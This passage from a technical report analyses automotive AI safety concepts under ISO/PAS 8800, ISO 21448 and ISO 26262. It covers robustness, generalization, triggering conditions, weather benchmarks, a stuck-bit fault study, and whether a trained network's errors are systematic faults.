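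Automatic labelling makes even this division less clear. Abbaspour and colleagues report that developers use trained models to label large driving datasets, and that these models make unpredictable mistakes that people are slow to find. If such a model overlooks dark figures, the new network's training data has a defect caused by a tool, and the tool's weakness may come from its own training data. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues observed a similar problem with motorcycles, a rare class in BDD100K. The detector trained partly on automatic labels was worse at detecting motorcycles than the one that had produced the labels.

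Clause 15 covers tools for developing AI models, but according to ISO's scope statement, the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that themselves use AI methods. If a network misses dark figures because an AI-based labelling tool missed them in the training data, engineers can still trace the error back to the tool, but they would have to decide for themselves how to classify that cause.

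## Robustness and generalization

After the accident in the rain, engineers might say that the pedestrian detector isn't robust or that it generalizes badly. Both descriptions may be right, and both properties can be measured, but the developers can't tell from either one whether to collect photographs of raincoats or choose a larger network.

A model is robust if its output stays acceptable when its input changes slightly. It generalizes if it performs about as well on unseen inputs as on its training data. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) quotes a broader definition of robustness from the general AI vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989, in which a robust system maintains its intended performance "under any circumstances". By that definition, every failure to generalize is also a lack of robustness. ISO/PAS 8800 takes its AI definitions from ISO/IEC 22989 unless they conflict with safety-specific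 ones, so it may or may not use the broader meaning. The narrower meaning, limited to slight input changes, is more useful for tracing causes.

### The largest tolerated change

Robustness around a single input i is a distance. In the notation of Burton's safety contract, where M(i) is the output and G the guarantees it has to meet, it is:

r(i) = the largest ε such that G(i′, M(i′)) holds for every i′ with d(i, i′) ≤ ε

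Here d measures how much two inputs differ, for instance by the largest change to any one pixel. If r(i) is 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the detector still finds the pedestrian as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.01. The value varies between images and may be much smaller for a pedestrian the network barely detects than for one in a yellow vest.

Engineers can rarely calculate r(i) exactly for a large network, so they find lower and upper bounds for it, as Burton describes. For example, if they prove that no change below 0.002 causes a miss and find a change of 0.03 that does, r(i) lies between 0.002 and 0.03.

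A simplified detector helps explain why r(i) can be so small. Suppose it adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and reports a pedestrian if the total exceeds a threshold. For the image of the man, the total exceeds the threshold by 1. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 and the detector no longer reports a pedestrian. With 256 brightness levels, each pixel changes by only two or three levels, which people would hardly notice.

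Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Its typical effect is √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, a hundredth as large. A detector can therefore tolerate a noisy camera but fail on an adversarial pattern, a change designed to cause an error. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum. However, *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) suggests that a similar fragility in many dimensions may partly explain their weakness to such patterns.

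### The gap between training and use

Generalization concerns a whole distribution of inputs. Let R̂ be a network's average loss on its training examples, R_P its expected loss on new examples from the training distribution P, and R_Q its expected loss on the distribution Q that the car meets on the road. The gap between training and use then has two parts:

R_Q − R̂ = (R_P − R̂) + (R_Q − R_P)

The first bracket is the gap within the training distribution P, and the second is the effect of a shift away from P. Detector C, for example, missed 1.5% of the pedestrians in its training images and 9% in its test images, a gap of 7.5 points. If it missed 14% in its first winter on the road, the shift would add 5 points, for a total gap of 12.5. An ordinary held-out test can't measure those 5 points, because its images come from P.

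A detector can have a small gap and still perform badly. Detector D also missed 9% of the test pedestrians, but its gap was only one point because it did badly on its training images too. A detector that never reported anyone would have no gap, because it would miss every pedestrian in both sets of images.

The distribution can also shift without any unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. If 5% of the pedestrians in the training distribution appear at night, its expected miss rate is 2.9%. In a taxi that encounters half its pedestrians at night, the expected rate is 11%, even though each night scene resembles some in the training data. ISO's August 2024 draft has separate headings for distributional shift and for out-of-distribution data, meaning inputs unlike those in training.

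*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, 2023) separates shifts that happen over time, such as changing seasons, changing fashion and ageing sensors, from mismatches that arise when developers collect data with another camera, in another region or from a simulator. Developers can't prevent changes in fashion, but they can address the mismatches in advance.

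### One link after the root causes

Lack of robustness and lack of generalization are flaws in a trained model, and they can result from flaws in what went into it, such as missing requirements, gaps in the training data or an unsuitable architecture. For example, if the training images contain no raincoats, the network may generalize badly to people in raincoats and then miss someone wearing one. If an accident database lists both "data gap" and "lack of generalization" as root causes, the people filling in the form will classify identical cases inconsistently. Nobody could then use the database to count how many accidents better data might have prevented.

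r(i) alone is also not enough to choose a remedy. Three detectors may have the same r(i) for an image taken through a wet lens, but one needs a new requirement, another needs more wet-weather images and the third needs a larger network.

Burton keeps the levels apart in his analysis of a pedestrian detector. He puts lack of robustness and lack of generalization in a column headed "Insufficiency" and their causes in another. These are the relevant rows, slightly reworded:

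| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure in design | Measure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect classification | Lack of generalization | Underspecification, lack of scalable oversight | Balanced training set | None |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalization | Underspecification, lack of scalable oversight | Balanced training set | Comparison with other sensor data |
| False detection | Lack of generalization | Distributional shift | None | Out-of-distribution detection |
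| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | How deep networks respond to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training | Robustness certificates |

Burton's table lists lack of generalization three times, with two different sets of causes. It gives a balanced training set as the design measure for one set and no design measure for distributional shift. Someone who knew only that the detector generalized badly couldn't choose between these rows. The robustness row is less convincing because its "cause" nearly repeats the insufficiency.

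*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) also treats poor robustness and poor generalization as insufficiencies of a deep neural network (DNN), and the specification, network layout and training process as reasons for them. Pavlitska and colleagues adopt an older definition of an insufficiency as "a property of a trained DNN model". They also report that ISO/PAS 8800 lists robustness and generalization capability among the safety-related properties of AI models, alongside reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. ISO discusses such properties in Annex D, separately from the root cause classes in clause 6.7.2. This suggests that the properties are distinct from the root causes, but the two lists could still overlap.

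Abrecht and colleagues list "brittleness", a tendency for the output to change greatly when the image changes but its meaning does not, as a *source* of functional insufficiencies, alongside label quality and data leakage. They write that this approach has already inspired ISO/PAS 8800. They accept that their categories partly overlap, because an effective measure will cover everything in the overlap. This is reasonable for a checklist of things to guard against, since a second sensor helps with a brittle network whatever made it brittle, but it works less well for explaining an accident that has already happened.

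A stronger argument for calling brittleness a root cause is that some of it may be inherent to neural networks. Pavlitska and colleagues distinguish a network's "nature", such as its basic architectural properties, from its "nurture", such as its data, training and labels. If every available network is sensitive to adversarial patterns, no particular mistake by the developers explains why theirs is. Even then, the sensitivity would result from the decision to use a neural network for the task, so that decision would be the root cause.

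Robustness tests are also useful in practice because a carmaker can act on them without knowing the root cause of the errors. A carmaker that buys a trained network may never see the training images, but it can add noise to test images and count the misses. If the result is bad, it can reject the network, restrict the operational design domain or add a radar. Burton himself asks for evidence about properties that engineers can measure directly on the model.

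Robustness and generalization are worth measuring and recording. For example, "Not robust to motion blur, cause unknown" is a useful entry in an accident report. It should be listed as an insufficiency, and the root cause should be left open until someone has run comparisons that separate the effects of the data from those of the architecture.

R_Q depends on what the network encounters on the road as well as on the network itself, so a model can start to generalize worse even if its weights stay the same, for instance when a new style of coat becomes popular. Generalization is therefore a property of a model in relation to its conditions of use. Robustness likewise depends on which changes engineers decide to consider.

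### Fog, sensor noise and adversarial patterns

The boundary between robustness and generalization isn't sharp. Fog, for example, could be classed under either. Sämann and colleagues put different weather under generalization, because it changes the distribution of inputs, but put raindrops or dirt on the sensor under robustness. Burton puts both poor weather and sensor noise under robustness.

Researchers can add artificial fog to a clear photograph and increase it until the detector fails, which gives an estimate of how much change the detector tolerates. Real fog images usually have no matching clear photograph, so researchers can only compare average performance on two sets of images, which measures the effect of a shift between them. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) describes both kinds of data. The KITTI-C benchmark adds simulated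 corruptions at five levels of severity, while the DENSE dataset has real fog with a visibility of 20 to 100 metres. DENSE also includes 1,500 samples from a fog chamber, where researchers could in principle record the same scene with and without fog.

The density of the fog also matters. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. At a visibility of 1,000 metres, a pedestrian 30 metres away keeps about 91% of their contrast, so the image changes only slightly. At a visibility of 100 metres, the same pedestrian keeps 41%, and one 60 metres away keeps only 17%. The more distant pedestrian looks quite unlike one in clear weather, and the network's chance of detecting them depends heavily on whether it was trained on fog. Contrast falls gradually as fog thickens, so any dividing line between a "slightly changed" input and a "new" one is a convention.

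Sensor noise from a brief disturbance is a matter of robustness. A camera that grows noisier with age, however, adds noise to every image it takes from then on. Abrecht and colleagues count ageing sensors as a distributional shift over time, although a single noisy image may be identical in both cases.

Adversarial patterns are the clearest reason to keep separate formulas for robustness and generalization. They almost never occur by chance, so they hardly affect the expected loss in ordinary traffic, and a detector can generalize well while r(i) is tiny. Improving one property can also harm the other. Abrecht and colleagues note that adversarial training, in which developers add such patterns to the training images, may lower performance on ordinary data or reduce robustness to some other corruptions.

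### A battery estimator with stuck bits

Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, also tested the robustness of the battery-charge estimator in their case study. The estimator is a recurrent network that another team had trained on six discharge cycles. It makes each estimate from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature.

The software scales each reading to between 0 and 1 and stores it as a 64-bit number. To simulate a permanent fault, the researchers held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 from the start of the discharge. They tested both values for bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, 372 combinations in total, and compared the network's estimates with those it made from undamaged readings.

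Voltage faults caused the largest deviations, followed by current and then temperature. The deviations were significant for bits in the exponent, which sets a number's scale, and shrank rapidly for the later bits, which hold its fine detail. Skoglund and colleagues plot the deviations for each bit but give no single figure for their size. For bits stuck at 1, they also report where in the discharge each input had its largest effect. The last column below follows from the number format.

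| Input | Bit stuck at 1 | Where the effect was largest | What happens to the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 11 | Below about 44% charge | Multiplied by 4 |
| Current | 12 | Above about 72.6% charge | Multiplied by 2 |
| Temperature | 12 | Below 32.9% charge | Multiplied by 2 |

A voltage reading of 0.4 thus becomes 1.6, well outside the range from 0 to 1 that the network expects. The change is large, so it provides little evidence about robustness in the narrow sense, and a simple range check would catch it. Forcing the last bit, by contrast, changes the reading by less than a trillionth of a percent. A range check would miss some bits stuck at 0, because they turn a reading into almost exactly zero, which is still within the permitted range.

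The experiment identifies the faults a monitor has to catch, but explains much less about why the network reacts as it does. Skoglund and colleagues trace the affected charge ranges largely to the number format. Temperature stays close to 1 throughout the discharge, so its bit 11 is already 1 and forcing it to 1 has no effect. The ranking of the inputs must have another explanation, since stuck-at-0 faults in temperature distorted the data most but the estimates least. The researchers suspect that the network weights its inputs differently, but find the mechanism hard to determine. If temperature also barely varied in the training data, training would have done little to make the network use it, and the root cause would lie in the data. Nobody has tested this, but the team plans to investigate training with faulty readings, which would be a step towards an answer.

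Two details limit what the results show about safety. The study compares disturbed estimates with the network's own undisturbed estimates, not with the battery's true charge, so a disturbed estimate could be closer to the truth. Both of the study's measures also ignore the direction of the deviation, although Skoglund and colleagues associate the most severe hazard, a battery that releases gas into the passenger compartment, with estimates that are too low.

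### Bad weather and damaged sensors

Most robustness tests for driving perception use simulated corruption of sensor data. The benchmark nuScenes-C, for example, corrupts camera images and the point clouds of a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes a simulation in which fog alters the images and removes lidar points depending on their distance. Snow adds false points, and night darkens the images but does not change the lidar data. Because the scene stays the same, any loss of accuracy comes from the simulated corruption. Real snow could have a different effect if the simulation is unrealistic.

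The results depend strongly on which sensor's data is degraded, and a single robustness score would hide such differences. *MambaFusion* (2026), which combines camera and lidar data, kept 99.2% to 100% of its performance when parts of the lidar data were missing or disturbed. It did worse in snow, which degrades both sensors at once, scoring 1.9 points below an earlier system. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that corrupted lidar data lowered the accuracy of all the tested models more than corrupted camera data did.

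The names of these tests can be confusing because some papers mix the terms for robustness and distributional shift. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) compares robustness across 27 "OOD corruptions" (OOD means out-of-distribution). In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) use the name "Weather Robustness Index" for a measure of distributional shift. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another dataset, ACDC. Their index divides a detector's average score in the four difficult conditions by its score in clear weather.

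| Detector | Score in clear weather | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night | Average score in difficult conditions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 43.7 | 0.73 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 50.1 | 0.75 |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 50.9 | 0.75 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 45.0 | 0.80 |
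| DETR | 28.0 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 19.2 | 0.69 |

All five detectors lost at least half their score at night. The ranking by index is less useful, because Faster R-CNN comes first even though YOLO11m has a higher average score in the difficult conditions. YOLO11m has a lower index only because it starts from a better score in clear weather.

The two datasets come from different places and cameras, so the losses combine the effect of the weather with everything else that differs. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog than in clear weather, probably because the foggy scenes were easier in some other way, so this result doesn't show that fog is harmless. Testing the detectors on clear-weather images from the same streets and cameras as the ACDC scenes would help separate these effects. Some of the figures are also based on very few objects. Scores for trucks fell by 73% to 91% at night,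 but the night images contain only 22 trucks. The loss of 35% to 49% for pedestrians is more reliable because it is based on 829 people.

Mahin and colleagues also measured how well the detectors' confidence was calibrated. The three YOLO models stayed well calibrated even at night, with an average discrepancy of less than 2 percentage points. However, the calculation includes only the detections a network reports, so good calibration doesn't rule out missed pedestrians.

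The researchers deliberately left bad weather and darkness out of the training data, which is a likely root cause of the detectors' poor performance at night. Retraining the same detectors with night images would show how much of the loss this gap explains.

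## How AI insufficiencies relate to SOTIF triggering conditions

When developers train a detector only on clear daytime images, the lack of night images is a root cause of an insufficiency, and darkness is the triggering condition that activates it.

The insufficiency is in the model, the triggering condition is in the driving scenario, and the error needs both:

| | Man in a yellow vest | Man in a dark raincoat |
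|---|---|---|
| Network trained with raincoats | Detected | Detected |
| Network trained without raincoats | Detected | Missed |

Engineers can therefore prevent the error from either side. They can retrain the network, or they can restrict the car to roads without pedestrians.

ISO (2022) defines functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions in terms of each other, so engineers cannot establish one without the other. They find the triggering condition by varying the scene while keeping the network fixed, then show that the insufficiency lies in the network by testing a changed network on the same scene.

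### Vehicle level and element level

An insufficiency can belong to a single element or to the whole vehicle, and the triggering condition can differ between the two levels. For example, a camera network may miss dark figures at dusk, and the radar may lose people standing next to a metal guardrail. Dusk and dark clothing are enough to trigger the camera network's error. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects someone, the vehicle-level trigger also includes the guardrail. A list of triggers for the camera network would include many situations the car handles safely and would omit guardrails.

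Nolte and colleagues describe a vehicle-level case in which a car passes parked vehicles and a pedestrian is hidden behind one of them. The functional insufficiency is that the car can't correctly predict what hidden pedestrians will do. The specification doesn't account for hidden areas that may contain people, and the triggering condition is a pedestrian in such an area. Harm can result even if every sensor output is correct. Nolte and colleagues list the gap in the specification separately from the functional insufficiency, although ISO 21448 counts it as one kind of functional insufficiency. Their distinction is closer to one between cause and effect, since the gap explains why the car can't make the prediction.

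ISO 21448 also has guidance on machine learning in Annex D.2, titled "Implications for Machine Learning" (Simkin, 2023, *AI and Functional Safety*). According to Torc's *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Annex D describes the need for an "analysis of off-line training process of machine learning algorithms". Off-line training takes place before the network goes into the car.

An annex on the same subject in the 2019 ISO edition shows roughly what such an analysis involves. It describes how developers collect and annotate data, train the network and then check it on separately collected data, because the network may have learned coincidental correlations. It recommends reviewing each step for possible sources of bias, such as too little variety in the vehicles, drivers and routes used to collect data. ISO reworked the annexes for the 2022 edition, so D.2 may differ. Both versions cover how a network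 acquires insufficiencies, not which scenes activate them. ISO presents ISO/PAS 8800 as harmonising the concepts in D.2 and adding guidance on safety requirements, analyses and evidence for machine learning.

### Influencing factors

Hawkins reports that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to be able to trace each refined AI safety requirement either to an external requirement, assumption or critical scenario, or to the "potential influencing factors or root causes of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions".

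A workable meaning of "influencing factor" is something that makes an error more or less frequent without itself activating the insufficiency. For a network that performs badly in fog, the terms could apply like this:

| Term | Example | How engineers could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Fog between the car and a pedestrian | Remove the fog and keep the network |
| Influencing factor | The month of November | Compare November with June at the same visibility |
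| Functional insufficiency | The network detects low-contrast figures poorly | Run another network on the same foggy images |
| Root cause | The training set has no foggy images | Add foggy images and retrain with the same settings |

Fog is more common in November, but at the same visibility the network performs no worse in November than in June. Banning the car from the road in November would prevent some errors, but it would also keep the car off the road on many clear days and would not prevent errors in March fog.

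The wording that Hawkins reports can also mean that triggering conditions have root causes. This reading makes less sense for fog, which has natural causes, than for triggers that the carmaker helps to create, such as light from oncoming headlamps that the windscreen scatters into the camera.

### Is an unfamiliar animal the trigger?

In UL's example of an animal missing from the training data, imagined earlier as a wild boar, the animal seems to have two roles. UL calls its presence on the road the triggering condition and adds that this may reveal an insufficiency of specification. The two roles are compatible because the data gap existed before any boar crossed the road. The boar activates the weakness, and the missed detection is evidence of it.

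"Unfamiliar object" is a poor description of a triggering condition because it depends on the network as well as the scene. Two cars with different networks can meet the same wild boar, and it may be unfamiliar to only one of them. An engineer who records the scenario as "unfamiliar object" is already guessing at the root cause. "Wild boar, 30 metres ahead, at night" describes only the scene and stays true after the network is retrained.

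If the network would also have missed a deer in the same place, the trigger is more likely to be the darkness or a bush in front of the animal than the boar itself. Engineers can check this by simulating other animals in the same position. The 2019 edition of the SOTIF specification lists "animal jumping out" among the factors from which to build test scenarios. A team that always used a deer would cover this factor but miss a problem specific to boar.

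### Fog in the test set and on the road

How often a network fails depends on how common its triggering conditions are. Suppose a network gives wrong outputs for 10% of foggy inputs and 0.1% of all others, and fog makes up 1% of the test set but 5% of real driving. The network will then be wrong on about 0.2% of test inputs and about 0.6% of inputs in real driving.

| | Test set | Road |
|---|---|---|
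| Errors in fog, as a share of all inputs | 0.01 × 10% = 0.100% | 0.05 × 10% = 0.500% |
| Errors without fog, as a share of all inputs | 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.099% | 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.095% |
| Total error rate | about 0.2% | about 0.6% |
| Share of the errors that occur in fog | 50% | 84% |

Both columns describe the same network with the same insufficiency. The network fails three times as often on the road as in the test because the triggering condition is more common on the road. If the requirement allowed an error rate of 0.3%, the network would pass the test but violate the requirement in traffic.

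Developers who relied on the test set would also misjudge what to improve. In the test, halving the error rate in fog lowers the total error rate by 0.05 percentage points, as does halving the error rate in all other conditions. On the road, the improvement in fog lowers the total by 0.25 points, while the improvement in other conditions still lowers it by only 0.05.

Developers who know how common fog is on the road can correct the overall error rate, but only roughly. If only 100 of 10,000 test images are foggy, ten errors among those 100 are consistent with a true error rate in fog of about 5% to 18%, which puts the overall rate on the road between roughly 0.3% and 1%.

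Developers who don't know the real mix of conditions can instead apply the target to each condition separately. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, write the overall error rate as the sum of the error rates in each condition, weighted by how often that condition occurs. This sum cannot exceed the rate in the worst condition, so a detector that meets its target in every condition meets it under any mix. The argument holds only if the fog on the road resembles the fog in the test. Meeting the target in every condition is also demanding, since the example network would have to cut its error rate in fog from 10% to 0.3%.

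"Fog" describes the trigger incompletely, since 90% of foggy inputs cause no error. A narrower description, such as "visibility below 100 metres and a pedestrian more than 40 metres away", might account for most of the errors.

### Errors that no scenario description captures

The 0.1% of errors outside fog have no named trigger. Some may have a trigger that nobody has found yet, and others may have no trigger that can be described.

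A parked car's camera could record 1,000 frames of a woman standing at the kerb in steady light, and the detector could find her in 999 of them and miss her in one. The same description of the scene would fit every frame. The missed frame would differ only in sensor noise, which changes the brightness of some pixels by a few levels.

In Burton's model, triggering conditions are "certain inputs", so that frame qualifies. ISO 21448, however, requires a condition of a scenario, and here the scenario didn't change. The 2019 edition had a better term for this case, "erroneous pattern", defined as an "input that can trigger unintended behaviour", but the 2022 edition doesn't define it.

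In Hawkins's account, developers define the input space by meaning, such as roads, weather and signs, and by data format, including image size and resolution. They can add a noise limit to the data format and reject frames that exceed it, but they can't list the patterns below the limit that cause a miss. If each of a million pixels can be slightly brighter, slightly darker or unchanged, there are 3 to the power of a million possible patterns.

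When an error has no identifiable trigger, it seems more honest to record it as a rate, for instance "one frame in 1,000 in steady daylight", than to invent a trigger. A rate is also enough for engineers to choose a remedy, such as a tracker that bridges single missed frames. Restricting the operational design domain wouldn't help, because there is no condition to exclude.

A deliberately designed pattern, such as a sticker on a stop sign, can be easier to describe. But ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so if the sticker is an attack, its consequences may fall outside the standard, even though a leaf on the sign could activate the same insufficiency.

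### Combinations of ordinary features

Some triggering conditions combine features that are harmless on their own. ISO's definition allows for such combinations, so the difficulty is in finding them.

Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in light clothes by day, 2% of those who either wear dark clothes or appear at dusk, but not both, and 30% of those in dark clothes at dusk. One pedestrian in ten appears at dusk and, independently, one in ten wears dark clothes. A test report that lists the two features separately shows a miss rate of 4.8% for dusk and 4.8% for dark clothes, but not the 30% rate for the combination.

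The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of factors. The 2019 edition builds an example scenario from eight factors, including the weather, the shape of the road and what the car is doing. With five values for each factor, there are 390,625 possible scenarios. Covering every pair of values takes at least 25 scenarios, every triple at least 125, and every set of four at least 625. Engineers usually cover only pairs or triples, so they may never test a trigger that needs a specific combination of four values.

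Traditional safety analysis is poorly suited to such triggers. In a thesis on modelling performance limitations, Adee points out that failure mode and effects analysis assumes a single failure at a time, while fault tree analysis assumes that basic events are independent. Both usually rely on what experts already know, and teams tend to treat the result as finished. An expert may well think of dusk and dark clothing without suspecting that together they are 15 times as harmful as either alone.

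### Triggers inside the vehicle

A network can also fail because of the input it receives from another component. In Hawkins's traffic-sign system, a pre-processing step evens out the light levels in an image before the network receives it. Suppose this step brightens a dark frame, which also amplifies the noise, and the network then misses a sign, even though both components meet their own requirements. What counts as the trigger depends on where engineers draw the system boundary. It is the noisy frame for the network alone, but the darkness outside for the AI system as a whole.

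A triggering condition is harder to connect with the scenery when it depends on the state of the system. Hawkins describes a database of detected objects with a finite capacity, so the software has to merge and discard entries. On a crowded street, it might discard a cyclist whom the network had detected correctly, and the decision-making software would then act on a database that omits the cyclist. The same cyclist would have stayed in the database on an emptier street, so no feature of the cyclist caused the omission.

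ISO 21448 notes in its definitions that a scene can include aspects of the vehicle itself, such as tyre pressure and the presence of failed parts. A full database could count as such an aspect, but a team that builds its scenarios from weather, roads and traffic is unlikely to include one.

Teams may also overlook components that have no assigned safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* warns that analyses have traditionally left out parts labelled QM, which need only ordinary quality management, although these parts can contribute to SOTIF hazards once AI is involved. The source of a hazard may also be outside the car. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 includes interactions with external AI elements, for example when roadside equipment detects objects and ISO expects the detection to affect the vehicle's safety directly.

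### Searching for triggering conditions

ISO 21448 expects developers to identify potential triggering conditions. In *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (2025), Wan finds that no mature method exists for doing this systematically and proposes an ontology, a structured vocabulary that links scenarios, insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers several other approaches. One applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe control actions, to a lane-keeping assistant. Another, by Hacker and Seewig, uses insufficiencies and their triggers to detect errors made by a traffic-sign recognition network.

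*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI agents to search for triggering conditions. The agents write scenarios in a symbolic format, and a program runs them in the Unity-3D simulator. A scenario counts as a triggering condition if the automated system violates a safety constraint at any time during the run. Every trigger found this way already has a description, but the agents can find only triggers that their symbols can express, which excludes a single noisy frame. The definition is also looser than ISO's because it applies to the whole scenario rather than the specific condition within it. Engineers would still have to remove elements such as the rain, the lorry or the parked van one at a time to learn which of them contributed to the violation.

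Patel and Jung tested how two candidate triggering conditions, rain and long distance, affect a network that detects cars in lidar data. The detector combines four copies of the network and rejects detections on which the copies are too uncertain. The goal is to keep the share of false detections among those accepted in each frame, averaged over frames, below a set limit. They chose the uncertainty threshold in one condition and applied it unchanged in another.

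A threshold chosen in clear weather to limit false detections to 10% let through 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. A common measure of how well the uncertainty separates right from wrong detections didn't get worse in rain (0.844 in clear weather, 0.856 in rain), so an engineer who relied on it would have missed the increase in false detections. Separation did get worse with distance, and the share of false detections before filtering rose from 34% to 76% on one dataset and from 19% to 51% on the other.

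These figures treat every frame as independent, although successive frames show nearly the same scene. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, only 5 of 240 comparisons gave a clear answer, and none of the five showed a violated limit. They also calculate the least amount of data that could show that a detector meets a limit α:

n ≥ ln δ′ / ln(1 − α)

Here n is the number of independent recordings and δ′ is the accepted probability of a wrong conclusion. For a limit of 1% and a δ′ of 0.025, n must be at least 368, even if no recording contains a false detection. The validation set of nuScenes, one of the two datasets, has only 24 rainy daytime recordings.

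Both candidate conditions, rain and distance, are crudely defined. A recording counts as rainy if its text description contains the word "rain", whether that refers to a drizzle, a downpour or only a wet road. The rainy recordings also come from different places with different traffic, so something other than rain may have raised the error rate. For distance, a false detection has no real car to measure to, so "far" means far according to the detector. That makes the condition partly a property of the output rather than of the scene. Patel and Jung call rain and distance "potential" triggering conditions and don't show that either leads to hazardous behaviour, so neither is confirmed.

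### The engine control unit

The causal model in ISO/PAS 8800 also has to work for systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as the AI-tuned engine control unit that ISO gives as an example. The unit is outside that scope because it doesn't need information about what is on the road.

Whether SOTIF applies to a function depends little on how dangerous the function is or whether it uses AI. A draft of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2021) exempted airbags because engineers already have trusted methods for them. But it added that SOTIF work could become relevant if complex sensing of the road and the cabin replaced the accelerometers that set airbags off.

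Suppose a network controls an engine's torque, and its developers collected all the training data below 1,500 metres. On a cold mountain pass at 2,500 metres, the network requests too much torque and the car lurches towards the car ahead. The causal model fits this case well, because the root cause is a gap in the data, the insufficiency is in the network, and thin, cold air activates that insufficiency. The air would even meet ISO 21448's definition of a triggering condition, since a scene can include the weather and the state of the vehicle.

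The developers lack the process around the definition. ISO 21448 doesn't require them to search for triggering conditions, and scenario lists for traffic don't cover air pressure or fuel quality. They also need a target for how often the network may request the wrong torque, which has to come from vehicle-level analysis. Without ISO 21448, that leaves mainly ISO 26262, which assumes that the intended function is safe, so it is unclear which standard would provide the target.

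The search may be easier than for a camera. If the network has five inputs and engineers try 20 values of each, there are 3.2 million combinations, which a simulation could test in under an hour at 1,000 per second. Engineers would still have to consider how the inputs change over time, but they could describe every trigger they found briefly in numbers.

ISO is revising ISO 21448, and the revision was at the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The scope in the ISO project entry opens with the same definition of functional insufficiencies as the 2022 edition.

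## Whether a wrong output of a trained model is a systematic fault

When a pedestrian detector misses a man in a dark raincoat, the missed detection is an error or a failure under ISO 26262, not a fault. The fault would be whatever in the network causes it. People disagree about whether the network's weights contain such a fault when training went as planned. The answer affects developers' work because they should remove systematic faults under ISO 26262, but can accept a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448 if the remaining risk is low enough.

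### The argument that it is

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the general report also known as ISO/IEC TR 5469, takes its definition of a systematic failure from IEC 61508, the standard on which ISO 26262 is based. Such a failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. The argument applies this definition to a trained network:

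1. A network with fixed weights gives the same wrong output whenever it receives the same input.
2. Restarting the car or replacing its processor doesn't remove the error. Only retraining or redesign does.
3. A failure with these two properties is a systematic failure, so its cause is a systematic fault.

The claim about repetition holds only while the weights stay fixed, so it doesn't apply to a network that keeps learning in the car. ISO/IEC warn that such a network's behaviour gradually moves away from what the developers tested.

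Two images also count as the "same input" only if every pixel has the same value, which practically never happens in traffic. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged reprint of the ISO/IEC report, notes that AI models are often deterministic although their outputs seem probabilistic. Ordinary software can also look random. If a program crashes only when two rare inputs coincide, the failure seems unpredictable to drivers, but engineers still call the bug a systematic fault.

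**Rounding on parallel processors.** Even identical pixels don't guarantee identical outputs. A graphics processor adds up thousands of numbers in parallel, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. Near 100 million, for example, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 changes nothing:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

If the processor adds partial sums in whatever order its units happen to finish, two runs on the same image can differ.

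The differences in a detector are usually tiny. Suppose rounding changes a confidence by at most 0.000001 and the detection threshold is 0.5. Only a pedestrian whose confidence is within 0.000001 of the threshold can be detected in one run and missed in the next. If confidences were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two pedestrians in a million would be that close. A pedestrian with a confidence of 0.3 would be missed every time. Developers can often force a fixed order of addition, but this makes the detector somewhat slower.

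A trained model's wrong output can be a systematic fault even if it occurs only intermittently. Some ordinary programs fail only when one process happens to finish before another, and engineers still count the bug as systematic because the design permits the failure.

**Removal by redesign.** Besides retraining or redesigning the network, adding a tracker or keeping the car off the roads where the error occurs can also help. These are changes to the wider design or to operating procedures, which the IEC definition includes.

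A bigger problem is that the same reasoning applies to a camera that can't resolve a dark figure at 80 metres. Every car with that camera has the same limitation, and only a design change helps, but ISO 21448 treats this limitation as a performance insufficiency. If repetition and the need for redesign were enough to establish a systematic fault, little would remain within the scope of ISO 21448.

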